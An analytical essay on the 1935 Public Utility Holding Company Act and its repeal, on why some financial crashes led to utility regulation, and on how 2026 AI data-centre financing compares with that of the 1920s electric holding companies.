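This is a serious challenge to the FTC's account, at least as it concerns shareholders, because investors had money at stake. But share prices don't measure what customers pay. In the earlier example, a company that overstated the value of its plant by $20 million collected an extra $1.6 million a year from its customers. Suppose the parent owns 80 per cent of the common stock and outside investors own the rest. If the Act helps the commission correct the valuation, the parent loses $1.28 million a year and the outside investors lose $320,000. Both companies' shares fall, while customers save the same $1.6 million a year.

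The two studies also cover different times. Stock prices in 1935 reflected investors' fears, which included forced sales during a depression and possibly the new federal control of wholesale prices. Pérez-González measured outcomes twenty years later, after the economy had recovered and the SEC had supervised the break-up. He found that independent companies paid higher dividends, so shareholders who kept their stock may have done better than investors had expected.

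The evidence that customers gained is weaker than the evidence that companies became more efficient. Pérez-González found that independence had no systematic effect on electricity prices on average, so shareholders kept much of the benefit. But companies that left groups that had fought the Act in court, arguing that it would cause them severe economic losses, became more productive and also charged less than others. He concludes that these groups had been defending their ability to overcharge. That fits the FTC's findings, but the groups chose whether to sue, so this comparison is less reliable than the one based on distance.

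Competition from public power also makes it harder to tell whether the reforms lowered prices. The Tennessee Valley Authority and other public suppliers were pressing private companies to cut their rates, which William Emmons studied in a 1993 article, *Franklin D. Roosevelt, Electric Utilities, and the Power of Competition*. A fall in prices after 1935 could therefore have come from public competition, cheaper generation or the end of the holding groups.

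### How the arrangement wore down

Once the SEC had finished the break-up, it had much less to do. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, estimated in 1977 that slightly more than 100 holding-company systems were potentially subject to the Act, and that the SEC regulated only 14 of them. The rest were exempt, many because they operated mainly within one state. This was partly a success, since the Act had aimed to create companies that states could regulate. But GAO found that the SEC had not checked whether old exemptions still served the public.

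Exempt companies multiplied in the 1970s and 1980s, when many utilities set up new holding companies to enter other businesses. According to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Merger Menace*, this created a constituency for complete deregulation, and members of Congress introduced repeal bills in every session from 1982. The SEC itself recommended repeal in the early 1980s.

Larger power plants also made electricity cheaper for decades. The SEC's staff report puts the cost to consumers, in 1993 dollars, at $4 per kilowatt-hour in 1892, 60 cents in 1930 and 7 cents in 1970. Demand grew by about 7 per cent a year until the late 1960s, doubling roughly every decade, so companies could keep new plants busy. As long as costs fell, commissions could approve lower rates while companies still earned good profits.

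This stopped in the 1970s. Fuel and interest became more expensive, safety and environmental rules tightened, and customers began to save energy. The cost of running a nuclear plant rose from $17 per kilowatt of capacity in 1974 to almost $45 in 1982, in constant dollars. Engineers also learned to build small generators that were as cheap to run as large ones. Local wires were still a natural monopoly, but there was no longer a good reason for only one company to generate power.

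Congress first acted on this in the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, which required utilities to buy power from certain small producers and from cogenerators, plants that make both electricity and useful heat. A utility could have to pay as much as its "avoided cost", meaning what it would otherwise have spent to make or buy the same power. Most of these producers were exempt from the 1935 Act, so they could enter the business without coming under the SEC's control.

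The Energy Policy Act of 1992 went further by letting anyone, including a registered holding company, own plants that sold only at wholesale, without the SEC's approval. It also allowed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the successor to the Federal Power Commission, to order a utility to carry other companies' power over its lines. Congress had dropped a similar requirement from the 1935 bill.

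These changes made room for trading companies, which buy electricity from one company and sell it to another. Enron, which began in gas pipelines, became the best known before it failed in 2001. The 1935 Act defined an electric utility as a company that owned or operated facilities such as power stations or wires. Many traders owned only contracts, so they were outside the Act, much as holding companies had once been outside state regulation.

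### Repeal

In 1995 the SEC's staff recommended repealing the Act on certain conditions. They argued that general securities law now protected investors, that other agencies already reviewed many of the same transactions, and that the limits on geography and financing kept companies from adapting. The SEC's chairman wrote that the conduct that led to the Act had "all but disappeared". But companies had behaved well while the Act restricted them, so their record is only weak evidence of how they would behave without it. The staff partly recognised this, and wanted regulators to keep the power to inspect holding companies' books and police dealings within a group. They thought earlier repeal bills had failed largely because they ignored the need for these powers.

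GAO reported in 2005 that over two decades SEC staff had let investors acquire a growing list of rights to approve or block utilities' decisions without registering as holding companies.

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 repealed the 1935 law, effective February 2006. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*, this ended the SEC's authority over holding companies' mergers. A replacement law gave federal and state energy regulators more access to the companies' books, much as the SEC's staff had proposed. But it no longer limited a holding company to one integrated system, so a company could again own utilities in distant states.

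Repeal also removed a provision that had barred registered holding companies and their subsidiaries from giving company money to political campaigns. Van Orden (2022), in *Easing Restrictions to Corporate Influence*, used this change to study whether such money affects regulators. Repeal made direct contributions by utilities legal in 30 states, while state law still prevented them in the others. Van Orden compared changes in the shareholder returns that commissions allowed in the two groups of states, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if allowed returns fell by half a point where contributions became legal and by a full point elsewhere, the estimated effect of legal contributions would be an increase of half a point.

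He found that commissions allowed higher returns in the states where contributions had become legal. Even a small increase matters to customers because they pay it every year. Half a percentage point on $40 million of shareholders' money comes to $200,000 a year before tax.

The result assumes that the two sets of states would otherwise have followed similar paths. A commission might also raise the allowed return because investors have become more cautious, not because a company has paid for influence. But the finding is consistent with what happened in the Illinois election of 1926, when Insull paid for the campaign of the man who regulated his companies.

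## Why do some crashes lead to utility regulation and others not?

Most financial crashes lead to new rules for the people who raised, lent or audited the money, while the underlying business carries on much as before. After the collapse of 1932, Congress also decided who could own power companies and gave a federal agency control of their wholesale prices. Nothing similar followed the British electric-lighting crash of 1882, the American telecom crash and the fall of Enron in 2001–02, or the banking crisis of 2008. The main reasons are probably that households in 1932 depended on a single local supplier and that the states already had commissions that federal law could build on.

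### Britain's electric-lighting boom

Britain began regulating electric companies during a boom, months before the crash. Investors put £2.2 million of cash into thirty-nine electrical ventures in 1882, according to *The False Start* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025). About half went to Anglo-American Brush and the sixteen companies that had bought rights to its equipment. Brush sold arc lighting, which was harsh and suited streets and railway stations. Brush and its licensees raised about £1.2 million before 1883, while Edison had raised only about £370,000 by 1886.

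Outside investors in Brush paid £4 towards each £10 share and owed the rest whenever the directors called for it. The New Zealand Herald's *Electric Lighting*, a dispatch from London in mid-1882, described £4 shares selling at about £39. In August the directors used the money from the licensees to pay shareholders a special dividend of 100 per cent and themselves a bonus. In December they called for more money to repay bank loans they had not disclosed. The directors and their allies held fully paid shares, so the outsiders had to pay. By early 1884 the outsiders had paid £8 a share, and the share price was £1.

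Most of the licensees went into liquidation or reorganised, and sound electrical companies also found it hard to raise money. When Brush offered 5,000 new shares in 1887, investors bought only 1,354.

Parliament did not write its law in response to any of this. The House of Commons ordered the electricity bill printed on 3 April 1882, according to Gordon's *The State and Electrical Distribution*, and the Electric Lighting Act passed that August. The Act let the Board of Trade, a government department, authorise companies to supply electricity, and gave local councils the right to buy a company's system after twenty-one years. Such clauses were already common in Britain.

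Many historians blame the Act for Britain's slow start in electricity. Kennedy and Delargy's earlier *Shorting the Future?* (2020) used share prices to test this and found that regulation had no perceptible effect on the industry's launch in 1882. They blamed Brush's managers instead. They also calculated that fourteen companies that councils bought from their shareholders before 1914 had earned an average return of 12.8 per cent a year. This is good evidence that council purchase did not ruin investors, but it leaves out companies that the Act deterred people from starting. Their 2025 article finds that the Act did inhibit investment, with important exceptions. Parliament extended the twenty-one years to forty-two in 1888, and electrification began in earnest after that.

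### Telecoms and Enron

American telecom companies in the late 1990s built far more capacity than internet traffic needed. According to *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts* (MacCarthy, 2025), the crash eliminated half a million jobs, bankrupted twenty-three companies and reduced the value of telecom shares by $2 trillion. The largest company to go bankrupt was WorldCom, which had falsified its accounts.

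Enron, the energy trader, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. It had hidden much of its borrowing in special-purpose entities, separate legal shells set up for particular deals. Enron executives typically managed these entities, and the company backed them with pledges of its own shares. Cudahy and Henderson report that Enron owed $38.1 billion just before bankruptcy, although its latest quarterly accounts listed only $13 billion. As with Insull's bank loans, a falling share price triggered demands for cash that the company did not have.

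Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The House passed a bill in April, but the Senate acted only after the WorldCom scandal broke that summer. The Act created a board to inspect auditors and required companies to report on their financial controls, such as the rules on who may approve a payment. Coates (2025), in *Testimony of John C. Coates IV*, calls it essentially a disclosure law, because a company may keep weak controls as long as it tells investors about them.

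Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, points to four provisions of the act that went beyond disclosure. They required independent audit committees, restricted the other services a company could buy from its auditor, banned company loans to executives and made executives certify the accounts. She is right that these provisions regulate how companies run themselves, but they apply to listed companies of every kind and do not regulate the price or quality of telephone service or electricity.

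There was little pressure for a new system of telecom regulation because federal and state regulators already covered telephone companies and overbuilding had left customers with plenty of capacity. In electricity, Congress instead repealed the 1935 holding-company law less than four years after Enron failed.

### The banking crisis of 2008

In 2008 banks and other lenders held large amounts of risky mortgage debt, bought mostly with borrowed money. When house prices fell and borrowers defaulted, the lenders' own creditors began to withdraw their money. Millions of Americans lost their jobs or homes. The government took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant companies that guaranteed mortgages, and rescued the insurer AIG to prevent a failure that could have spread to other firms.

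The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened supervision of the largest financial companies. Its other main reforms were the Volcker rule, which restricted banks from trading for their own profit, and a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which wrote rules for products such as mortgages and credit cards (Coffee, 2018, *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*).

Bank supervision resembles utility regulation in some ways, since inspectors examine the books and a new bank needs permission to open. But its main purpose is to prevent failure, while a utility commission's is to secure service at a fair price. The Act did not let the new bureau cap interest rates, and banks remained free to turn borrowers away.

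### Why reform comes late

Cudahy and Henderson argue that officials loosen the rules or stop enforcing them during a boom, because nobody wants to be blamed for ending it, and then act after the crash. Much of the loosening happens through neglect. Between 1981 and 2001, the number of documents companies filed with the SEC grew by 81 per cent, while its staff grew by 29 per cent. When Enron failed, SEC staff had not reviewed its annual reports for more than three years.

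Politicians also blocked stricter rules. In 2000 Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, tried to stop accounting firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audited, since a firm that wants consulting work may hesitate to question a client's accounts. The firms lobbied hard, and Enron's chairman wrote to object. After members of Congress threatened to block funding to enforce the rule, Levitt settled for a weaker one. Two years later, with Enron bankrupt and its auditor collapsing, Congress passed a stricter version.

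The historian Stuart Banner found a similar pattern over a longer period. According to Romano, he found that new securities laws in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Britain and the United States came only after share prices had fallen.

This theory explains securities law better than utility law. The British Act of 1882, the first wave of American state commissions and the Senate's order for a utility inquiry in 1928 all came while the electric industry was growing fast. The theory also does not explain why Congress loosened utility law so soon after Enron. A crash makes it easier to pass a law, but the law does not have to deal with the industry that crashed.

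### Why reform fades

Coffee describes a cycle he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". A crisis angers the public, and Congress passes a strict law. Then public attention moves on, and the industry gradually weakens the law.

His explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson. Suppose a banking rule saves 10 million depositors $10 each and costs ten banks $10 million each. Both sides have $100 million at stake, but no depositor will spend a week in Washington to save $10, while each bank can easily afford a lobbyist. A crisis changes this for a time. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that ambitious politicians then find it worthwhile to organise the public themselves.

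Dodd-Frank is Coffee's main evidence. By 2018 Congress had raised the asset threshold for the strictest bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion, and regulators had never adopted the rules on bankers' bonuses that the Act called for. Coffee thinks the old threshold was probably too low, so he does not count every change as a defeat.

Coffee's earliest example is weaker. He presents Britain's Bubble Act of 1720, which restricted the formation of companies, as Parliament's angry reaction to the collapse of the South Sea Company's shares. But Parliament passed the Act in June, before the shares collapsed that autumn. As he notes, the South Sea Company supported it because it wanted fewer competitors. The Act therefore resembles Insull's campaign for state commissions more than the law of 1935.

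Some crisis laws have also lasted. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of 120 research papers on Sarbanes-Oxley, found that the Act had survived almost intact despite severe criticism. The holding-company law remained in force for seventy years, and the strongest pressure to loosen it came after the economics of power generation changed in the 1970s.

Coffee suggests that the laws passed after 1929 lasted longer because the public could see who the villains were and how the laws dealt with them. That fits Insull, although it is much easier to recognise such a villain afterwards than to predict how long a law will last. Europe, which Coffee treats as an exception, reformed its banking rules more slowly after 2008 but had not cut them back when he wrote, perhaps because no single election can change the government of the whole European Union.

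### Are crisis laws badly designed?

Romano argues that laws passed in a crisis tend to be bad because Congress acts in a hurry, before anyone knows much about what went wrong, and adopts proposals that reformers had been promoting for years. Like Cudahy and Henderson, she uses the auditing rule as an example. They see it as a sensible measure that the boom had blocked, but she thinks it was an old idea that the research gave legislators little reason to adopt. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2014), she adds that such laws are very hard to repeal, so the mistakes accumulate.

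Her evidence on cost is strongest for small companies. In one survey, companies with yearly revenue above $5 billion expected to spend $2.9 million each on outside help to comply with the rules on financial controls, at most 0.06 per cent of revenue. Companies with revenue below $25 million expected to spend $222,200, at least 0.9 per cent. Only ten small companies answered, so the exact figures are unreliable, but Coffee agrees that the rules cost small companies too much.

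Coates replies that compliance costs began to fall after 2007, when regulators simplified the auditing standard. Companies also had to correct their published accounts less often once their controls improved. He cites a 2005 survey in which 83 per cent of finance chiefs at large companies said the Act had increased investors' confidence, though only 33 per cent thought it had reduced fraud. He adds that 2021 was a record year for companies going public, so the Act did not shut down the market, though it may have had a smaller effect. In *Criticizing the Critics*, Brown (2006) thought the Act had improved how companies were run, but that there was not yet enough data to weigh the costs.

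The 1935 Act does not fit Romano's pattern well, because Congress could draw on seven years of findings from the Federal Trade Commission. She acknowledges that the securities laws of the 1930s followed long hearings and a change of government. She still doubts that they were worth their cost, partly because she sees bad monetary policy as the main cause of the Depression. But a law can protect people from misleading share offers without ending a depression.

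Four years after Dodd-Frank passed, regulators had finished only 52 per cent of the 398 rules it required. Coffee sees unfinished rules as one way an industry wins. Romano accepts that lobbying slowed the work, but she also blames Congress for giving regulators tasks it had not thought through.

She would make crisis laws expire after a set period unless Congress renews them, so that lawmakers could correct mistakes with better information. Coffee's reasoning suggests a danger: Congress might vote on renewal when the industry was still paying attention but the public no longer was. If the holding-company law had expired after five years, it would have ended in 1940, the year the SEC began formal proceedings against the largest groups.

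### Seven conditions

These theories mostly explain when reform comes, how good it is and how long it lasts. They are less useful for explaining why it sometimes takes the form of utility regulation. The history of the holding companies suggests seven conditions that may have mattered, and the table compares them across the four cases.

These few cases cannot prove what causes utility regulation. There are more conditions than crashes, and all seven conditions come from the American experience of 1932, so that case unsurprisingly meets them all. The other cases are useful mainly for showing which conditions can be present without leading to utility regulation.

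| Condition | Holding companies, 1932 | Britain, 1882 | Telecoms and Enron, 2001–02 | Banks, 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers depend on one supplier | Yes | No, they had gas | Only for local lines | No, but the economy needed the biggest banks |
| Many small savers lose money | Yes | Outside investors did; the number is unclear | Yes | Yes |
| The abuse sits in a gap between regulators | Yes | No electricity regulator before the Act | Yes | Partly |
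| An inquiry and a drafted remedy exist | Yes | A bill, before the crash | Old proposals, short inquiry | Some ready proposals |
| Lawmakers can copy a working model | State commissions | Council purchase | Securities law | Bank supervision |
| Political power changes hands | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The service outlives its owners' failure | Yes | Little was built | Yes | Not without rescues |

**Customers depend on one supplier.** This condition has the most support. A household in 1932 could not switch electric companies, so it needed someone to control the price. In 2002 nobody had to buy power from Enron, and long-distance telephone customers could choose between carriers. California's electricity shortage of 2000–01 also supports the condition. The state had opened its power market to competition, but customers still had only one set of wires and could not easily do without electricity.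 Federal regulators were slow to cap prices because they favoured free markets, but eventually stepped in more firmly.

The banks are a partial exception, because a customer could move to another bank but the whole economy suffered if several large ones failed together. Because the economy depended on them in this way, Congress regulated the banks' safety and left most of their prices alone.

**Many small savers lose money.** Their losses help to get a law passed, but usually one that protects investors, such as the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 or Sarbanes-Oxley. Romano cites Gallup polls in which the share of Americans with strong confidence in big business fell from 28 per cent in June 2001 to 20 per cent a year later. Congress responded with rules on accounts and auditors. In 1932 many savers were also customers of the companies they had invested in, which may have made it easier to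 turn their anger into support for utility regulation. Most of Enron's shareholders were not its customers.

**The abuse sits in a gap between regulators.** A gap gives reformers a clear target, but the American cases give this condition mixed support because Congress has not always closed the gap. In 1935 it closed the one that had left interstate wholesale prices and holding companies outside state control. Enron also worked in a gap, because the SEC's staff had concluded in 1994 that a power trader was not a utility under the 1935 Act. After Enron failed, Congress closed a different gap, in the supervision of auditors, who had largely policed themselves. Romano complains that Dodd-Frank did not deal directly with runs on "shadow banks", which borrow and lend much like banks but without the same rules.

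**An inquiry and a drafted remedy exist.** Existing proposals seem to affect what a law contains more than whether it passes. In 2002 the available proposals covered auditors and company boards, so Congress regulated those. By 1935 the Federal Trade Commission had documented how holding companies exploited local utilities, and Roosevelt's lawyers had drafted a bill to break up the holding companies. An inquiry and a drafted remedy therefore favour utility regulation only if the inquiry has studied the service and its customers as well as investors' losses.

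**Lawmakers can copy a working model.** In all four cases lawmakers extended a kind of regulation they already had. Having a model therefore cannot explain the different outcomes, but the type of model probably can. By 1935 state commissions had been setting electricity prices for nearly three decades, and the Federal Power Commission already existed to take on wholesale prices. In 2002 the obvious agency was the SEC, and in 2010 it was the Federal Reserve and the other bank regulators. Without the state commissions, Congress might well have stopped at the securities laws after Insull's collapse.

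**Political power changes hands.** A new government makes strong laws easier to pass, as the 1930s show. Romano gives an earlier example. In 1921, after farm prices had collapsed, farm groups that had helped elect a new Republican majority won the first federal law on futures trading, the buying and selling of contracts for later delivery of crops. But Sarbanes-Oxley passed without a change of power, a little over three months before an election, and Dodd-Frank followed a change of power but did not turn banks into utilities. A change of power seems to affect how far a law goes much more than whether it regulates a service.

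**The service survives its owners' failure.** Insull's power stations kept running after his holding companies failed, so the SEC could take until the early 1950s to restructure the industry without cutting off anyone's electricity. The railways had also given Congress time. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes how financiers consolidated the lines after the Panic of 1873, while the track stayed useful for decades. Federal regulation came in 1887 and took nearly twenty more years to become effective.

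The telecom crash weakens this condition, because much of the fibre-optic cable is still in use, yet no new utility regime followed. Lawmakers need a reason to regulate as well as a surviving service. When the service cannot survive on its own, they have to deal with that first. A large bank cannot easily keep operating while a court sorts out its debts, because its lenders and depositors leave as soon as they doubt it. In 2008 governments had to support the banks themselves to keep credit flowing, and much of the law that followed aimed to make another rescue less likely.

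## How does AI financing compare with that of the holding companies?

AI financing in 2026 has some features that made the electric holding companies fragile. Companies borrow through separate legal entities, and suppliers report sales to customers whose purchases they helped fund. But the biggest spenders, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, are not structured as pyramids. They earn large profits from other businesses, so they could probably survive an AI crash that ruined their weaker partners.

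Insull's power companies had reliable customers, but the layers of holding companies that owned them carried too much debt. AI companies have yet to show that customers will pay enough to cover the cost of chips that may last only about five years.

### Who pays for the data centres

Most of the money comes from a few very large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated that four of them spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Their forecasts of full-year spending rose between January and October.

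| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

These totals include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a July FactSet estimate of nearly $800 billion for the hyperscalers, which is higher because it also counts some leases and customers' advance payments.

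Until recently, these companies paid for much of their investment out of profits and had far less debt than other American firms. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, expects the five largest hyperscalers to spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026. According to the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026), this spending is outpacing their earnings, and some have begun to borrow. They sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, roughly what the four companies in the table spent in one quarter of that year.

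The other spenders have much less to fall back on. Neoclouds are compute providers that specialise in AI chips and usually borrow heavily to buy them. CoreWeave, the best known, owed $35.6 billion at the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The model developers rent much of their computing power from hyperscalers and neoclouds, so their revenue has to support a large part of the spending. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its internal target.

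### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. Chip makers and hyperscalers buy stakes in model developers or neoclouds, which promise in return to buy chips or computing power for several years.

Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for shares in a developer, and the developer uses the money to buy chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit, but no outside money has come in. The chip maker has spent $3 billion making chips and now owns shares that it values at $10 billion. The profit is real if the developer does well, but if the developer fails, the chip maker writes off the shares and its $7 billion profit becomes a $3 billion loss.

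In fourteen of these deals since 2023, investors and lenders provided about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments, according to *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Even if the customers spent all of that funding on their purchases, they would still have to find another $450 billion from their own sales or from new investors.

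If one of those customers gets into trouble, its supplier loses expected sales, the supplier's stake in the customer loses value, and the loans behind the deal then become riskier. Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*, reports that Wu called the danger from these deals a "triple whammy".

The closest match from the 1920s is the paper profit that holding companies made by selling property within their own groups. An even closer match comes from the power industry's early days, when makers of electrical equipment sometimes took a new power company's shares as payment.

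AI deals are less suspect than sales within a holding company group, because the supplier and customer have different owners, who can bargain over the price. The developer also uses the chips to serve paying customers. But the risk is similar, because in both cases a company's profits depend on the success of a business it has also invested in. If that business fails, both the company's profits and its investment suffer.

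### Special-purpose vehicles

A hyperscaler can also get a data centre without putting most of the debt on its own books. It does this through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to own one project. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes a common arrangement, which works like this for an invented $10 billion data centre:

1. A group of investors puts $2 billion into a new company. The hyperscaler contributes $400 million of this and so owns a fifth.
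2. The new company borrows the other $8 billion, mostly from private lenders.
3. It builds the data centre and leases it to the hyperscaler for many years.
4. The rent covers the interest and gradually repays the loan.

The hyperscaler invests only $400 million and treats the rent as a running cost. But it has promised payments that will repay most of an $8 billion loan, and it may also have guaranteed some of the debt. The BIS economists call this "shadow borrowing".

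Enron's special-purpose entities were similar in form. The 1920s equivalent was borrowing by the holding company itself, which state commissions could not inspect. In both cases, someone who looked only at the main business's accounts would miss much of the debt that depended on it.

However, a holding company's bondholders received only what was left after the power company had paid its own bondholders and preferred shareholders. The hyperscaler, by contrast, has to pay its rent before its shareholders receive anything, and the rent is small next to its total revenue. In 1930, a lease to Commonwealth Edison would have been a much safer investment than a bond from Insull Utility Investments.

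That safety depends on the terms of the lease. Many leases have exit clauses, according to the BIS, so a hyperscaler that no longer needs a data centre may be able to leave the lenders with it. Suppose the hyperscaler in the example leaves after five years, when the vehicle still owes $6 billion. If nobody else will rent the building at the old rate, the lenders lose money, unless the hyperscaler has guaranteed the debt.

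Outsiders often can't tell which of these would happen, because the companies disclose few details of the contracts. The BIS also sees a risk that borrowers have pledged the same asset to more than one lender. Investors still know far more than Insull's investors did, since the laws of 1933 and 1934 require listed companies to publish regular accounts and describe their main risks. But those laws don't require this of private borrowers, and the latest figures for OpenAI's revenue came from the press.

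### Loans against chips

Neoclouds rely much more on debt, often secured by their chips. A neocloud typically signs a contract to rent computing power to a customer for several years. A lender then advances most of the cost of the chips, and the neocloud repays the loan from the rent. If it stops paying, the lender can take the chips.

Suppose a neocloud buys $100 million of chips with a $70 million loan, which it repays in equal parts over five years. The chips also lose their value evenly over five years. After two years the neocloud owes $42 million and the chips are worth $60 million, so selling them would cover the debt. But if demand for AI collapses and the resale price of chips halves, they would sell for only $30 million, leaving the lender $12 million short. This is most likely to happen when the neocloud can't pay, because other neoclouds would then be selling the same kinds of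 chips to the same few buyers.

Insull had the same problem in 1931, when the slump that made it hard for him to repay also reduced the value of the shares he had pledged. A neocloud with fixed repayments is in a better position in one respect, because it can carry on as long as its customer pays the rent, whereas a bank could demand more shares from Insull as soon as the price fell. But Insull's lenders had the advantage that the power stations behind his shares would still be useful decades later.

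Neoclouds also need new loans to grow and to replace old ones, which makes them sensitive to interest rates. Lenders can change their minds quickly. CoreWeave issued one set of bonds in June 2026 at a yield of 9.675 per cent, and by mid-October those bonds yielded about 15 per cent on the secondary market. The average for companies with low credit ratings was 8.41 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026).

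The higher yield does not change the interest CoreWeave pays on bonds it has already sold, but replacing $1 billion of them at 15 per cent would cost the company about $53 million more each year. Middle West Utilities went into receivership in 1932 because its banks would not renew a loan at all.

### Private credit

Much of this lending is private credit, meaning loans that specialised funds make directly to companies. The funds get their money mainly from institutions such as insurers and pension funds. A fund usually holds a loan until the borrower repays it, so the loan rarely has a public market price.

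*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) estimated that private credit funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies, up from almost nothing about a decade earlier, and that the total could reach $300–600 billion by 2030. AI made up almost 8 per cent of all private credit, though only about 5 per cent of the average fund's loans. By June the BIS estimated that AI and information technology together made up about 15 per cent of the portfolios of direct lending funds, the main kind of private credit fund.

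Lenders charged AI companies nearly the same interest as other borrowers, 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark rate compared with 6.1, although the AI companies' loans were larger, averaging $169 million against $90 million. Aldasoro and colleagues see a contradiction between these loan terms and share prices, because shareholders were valuing AI companies as if they would earn extraordinary profits while lenders treated them as ordinary borrowers. This implies that either the shares were overpriced or the interest rates were too low.

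The two prices could both be right, because a lender gains nothing extra if the borrower becomes enormously successful and cares only about being repaid. But if the shares are a bet on a small chance of enormous success, disappointment is likely, and lenders ought to charge more. The similar loan terms are therefore a reasonable warning sign, though they don't prove that shareholders or lenders were wrong.

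In the 1920s, much of the holding companies' money came from individual savers, who knew which company had lost it. A retired teacher whose pension fund has invested in private credit probably doesn't know that she has lent money to a neocloud. Her loss would come later, mixed in with the results of hundreds of other loans, so she would be less likely to get angry at an AI company.

Most private credit funds are also less fragile than a holding company that relied on bank loans, because their investors agree to leave their money in for four to eight years. Funds for ordinary savers usually allow some withdrawals, and these funds have already come under pressure. The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks* listed five large managers, including Blackstone and KKR, that had limited withdrawals. The IMF thought the effect on the wider financial system would probably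 be contained.

### Chips and power stations

The most important difference between the two industries may be how long their equipment lasts. If both lose value evenly, a $100 million power station that lasts forty years loses $2.5 million a year, while $100 million worth of chips that last five years lose $20 million a year.

A data centre is somewhere in between. Aldasoro and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the building accounts for a quarter of the cost and the computing equipment for three-quarters. The table uses assumed lifetimes of forty years for the building and five for the equipment.

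| $100 million spent on | Value lost each year | Value lost in two idle years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power station | $2.5 million | 5% |
| Data centre with its equipment | $15.6 million | 31% |
| Chips alone | $20 million | 40% |

Power stations could outlast the SEC's slow break-up of the holding companies, but if a court took two years to decide who owned a bankrupt neocloud, the chips could lose 40 per cent of their value. The court would therefore have a strong reason to keep the chips running or sell them quickly.

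But a glut of short-lived equipment would also end sooner. If companies build too many data centres, the surplus chips will be obsolete within a few years, while the buildings and their grid connections will remain useful. The extra fibre-optic cable left after the telecom crash could keep competing with new cable for decades.

Nobody knows exactly how long an AI chip stays profitable. It may work for many years but become a poor use of electricity once newer chips do the same job with less. Yet an accountant has to choose a number, and the choice can determine whether a company reports a profit. Suppose the neocloud in the earlier example collects $28 million a year after running costs and pays $7 million in interest in its first year:

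- If the chips last six years, they lose $16.7 million a year, and the neocloud makes a profit of $4.3 million.
- If they last five years, they lose $20 million a year, and the profit is $1 million.
- If they last four years, they lose $25 million a year, and the neocloud makes a loss of $4 million.

The cash is the same in all three cases. Something similar happened to Middle West in 1932, when Arthur Andersen's new depreciation method made the company insolvent on paper. Estimates of useful life matter much more for chips than they did for power plants, because one year is a large part of a chip's life.

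### The fall in AI shares

Investors lost confidence in AI companies in the autumn of 2026. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, reached a record on 6 October. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) reported that CoreWeave's shares fell by about 15.5 per cent on 14 October. Several companies, including the Australian data-centre operator Firmus, postponed plans to go public. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told his staff that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of technology company and that he was confident in the business.

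*Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that by 20 November Nvidia's shares had fallen 47.5 per cent from their peak and the company had lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value. The day before, Anthropic had gone public at $83 a share in the largest initial public offering ever. Its shares rose to $115.10 in the first hours of trading and closed the next day at $88.91.

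On 4 December, Nvidia's shares fell another 7.8 per cent after a report that the company would probably miss the deadline for its quarterly accounts. Shares in Oracle, a hyperscaler that has borrowed heavily, reached their lowest level in more than three years. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) linked the wider fall in AI shares to news that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets.

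Share prices are an unreliable guide to what went wrong, because other factors moved them too. Higher interest rates hurt AI companies, whose profits lie mostly in the future, and CoreWeave's worst day in October began with bad news about American inflation.

The damage was also fairly narrow by December. Most American shares outside technology rose on the day Nvidia fell 7.8 per cent, according to AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026).

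### The case that AI is a bubble

A bubble is a period in which investors pay far more for assets than future earnings can justify. The simplest argument that AI is in a bubble compares the cost of the equipment with what it earns. If the four hyperscalers' $730 billion of spending in 2026 all went on data centres that lost value as in the table above, that one year of building would cost about $114 billion a year for the next five years. That excludes electricity, staff and interest, and the companies intend to keep building. OpenAI, one of the biggest customers, has revenue of about $50 billion a year.

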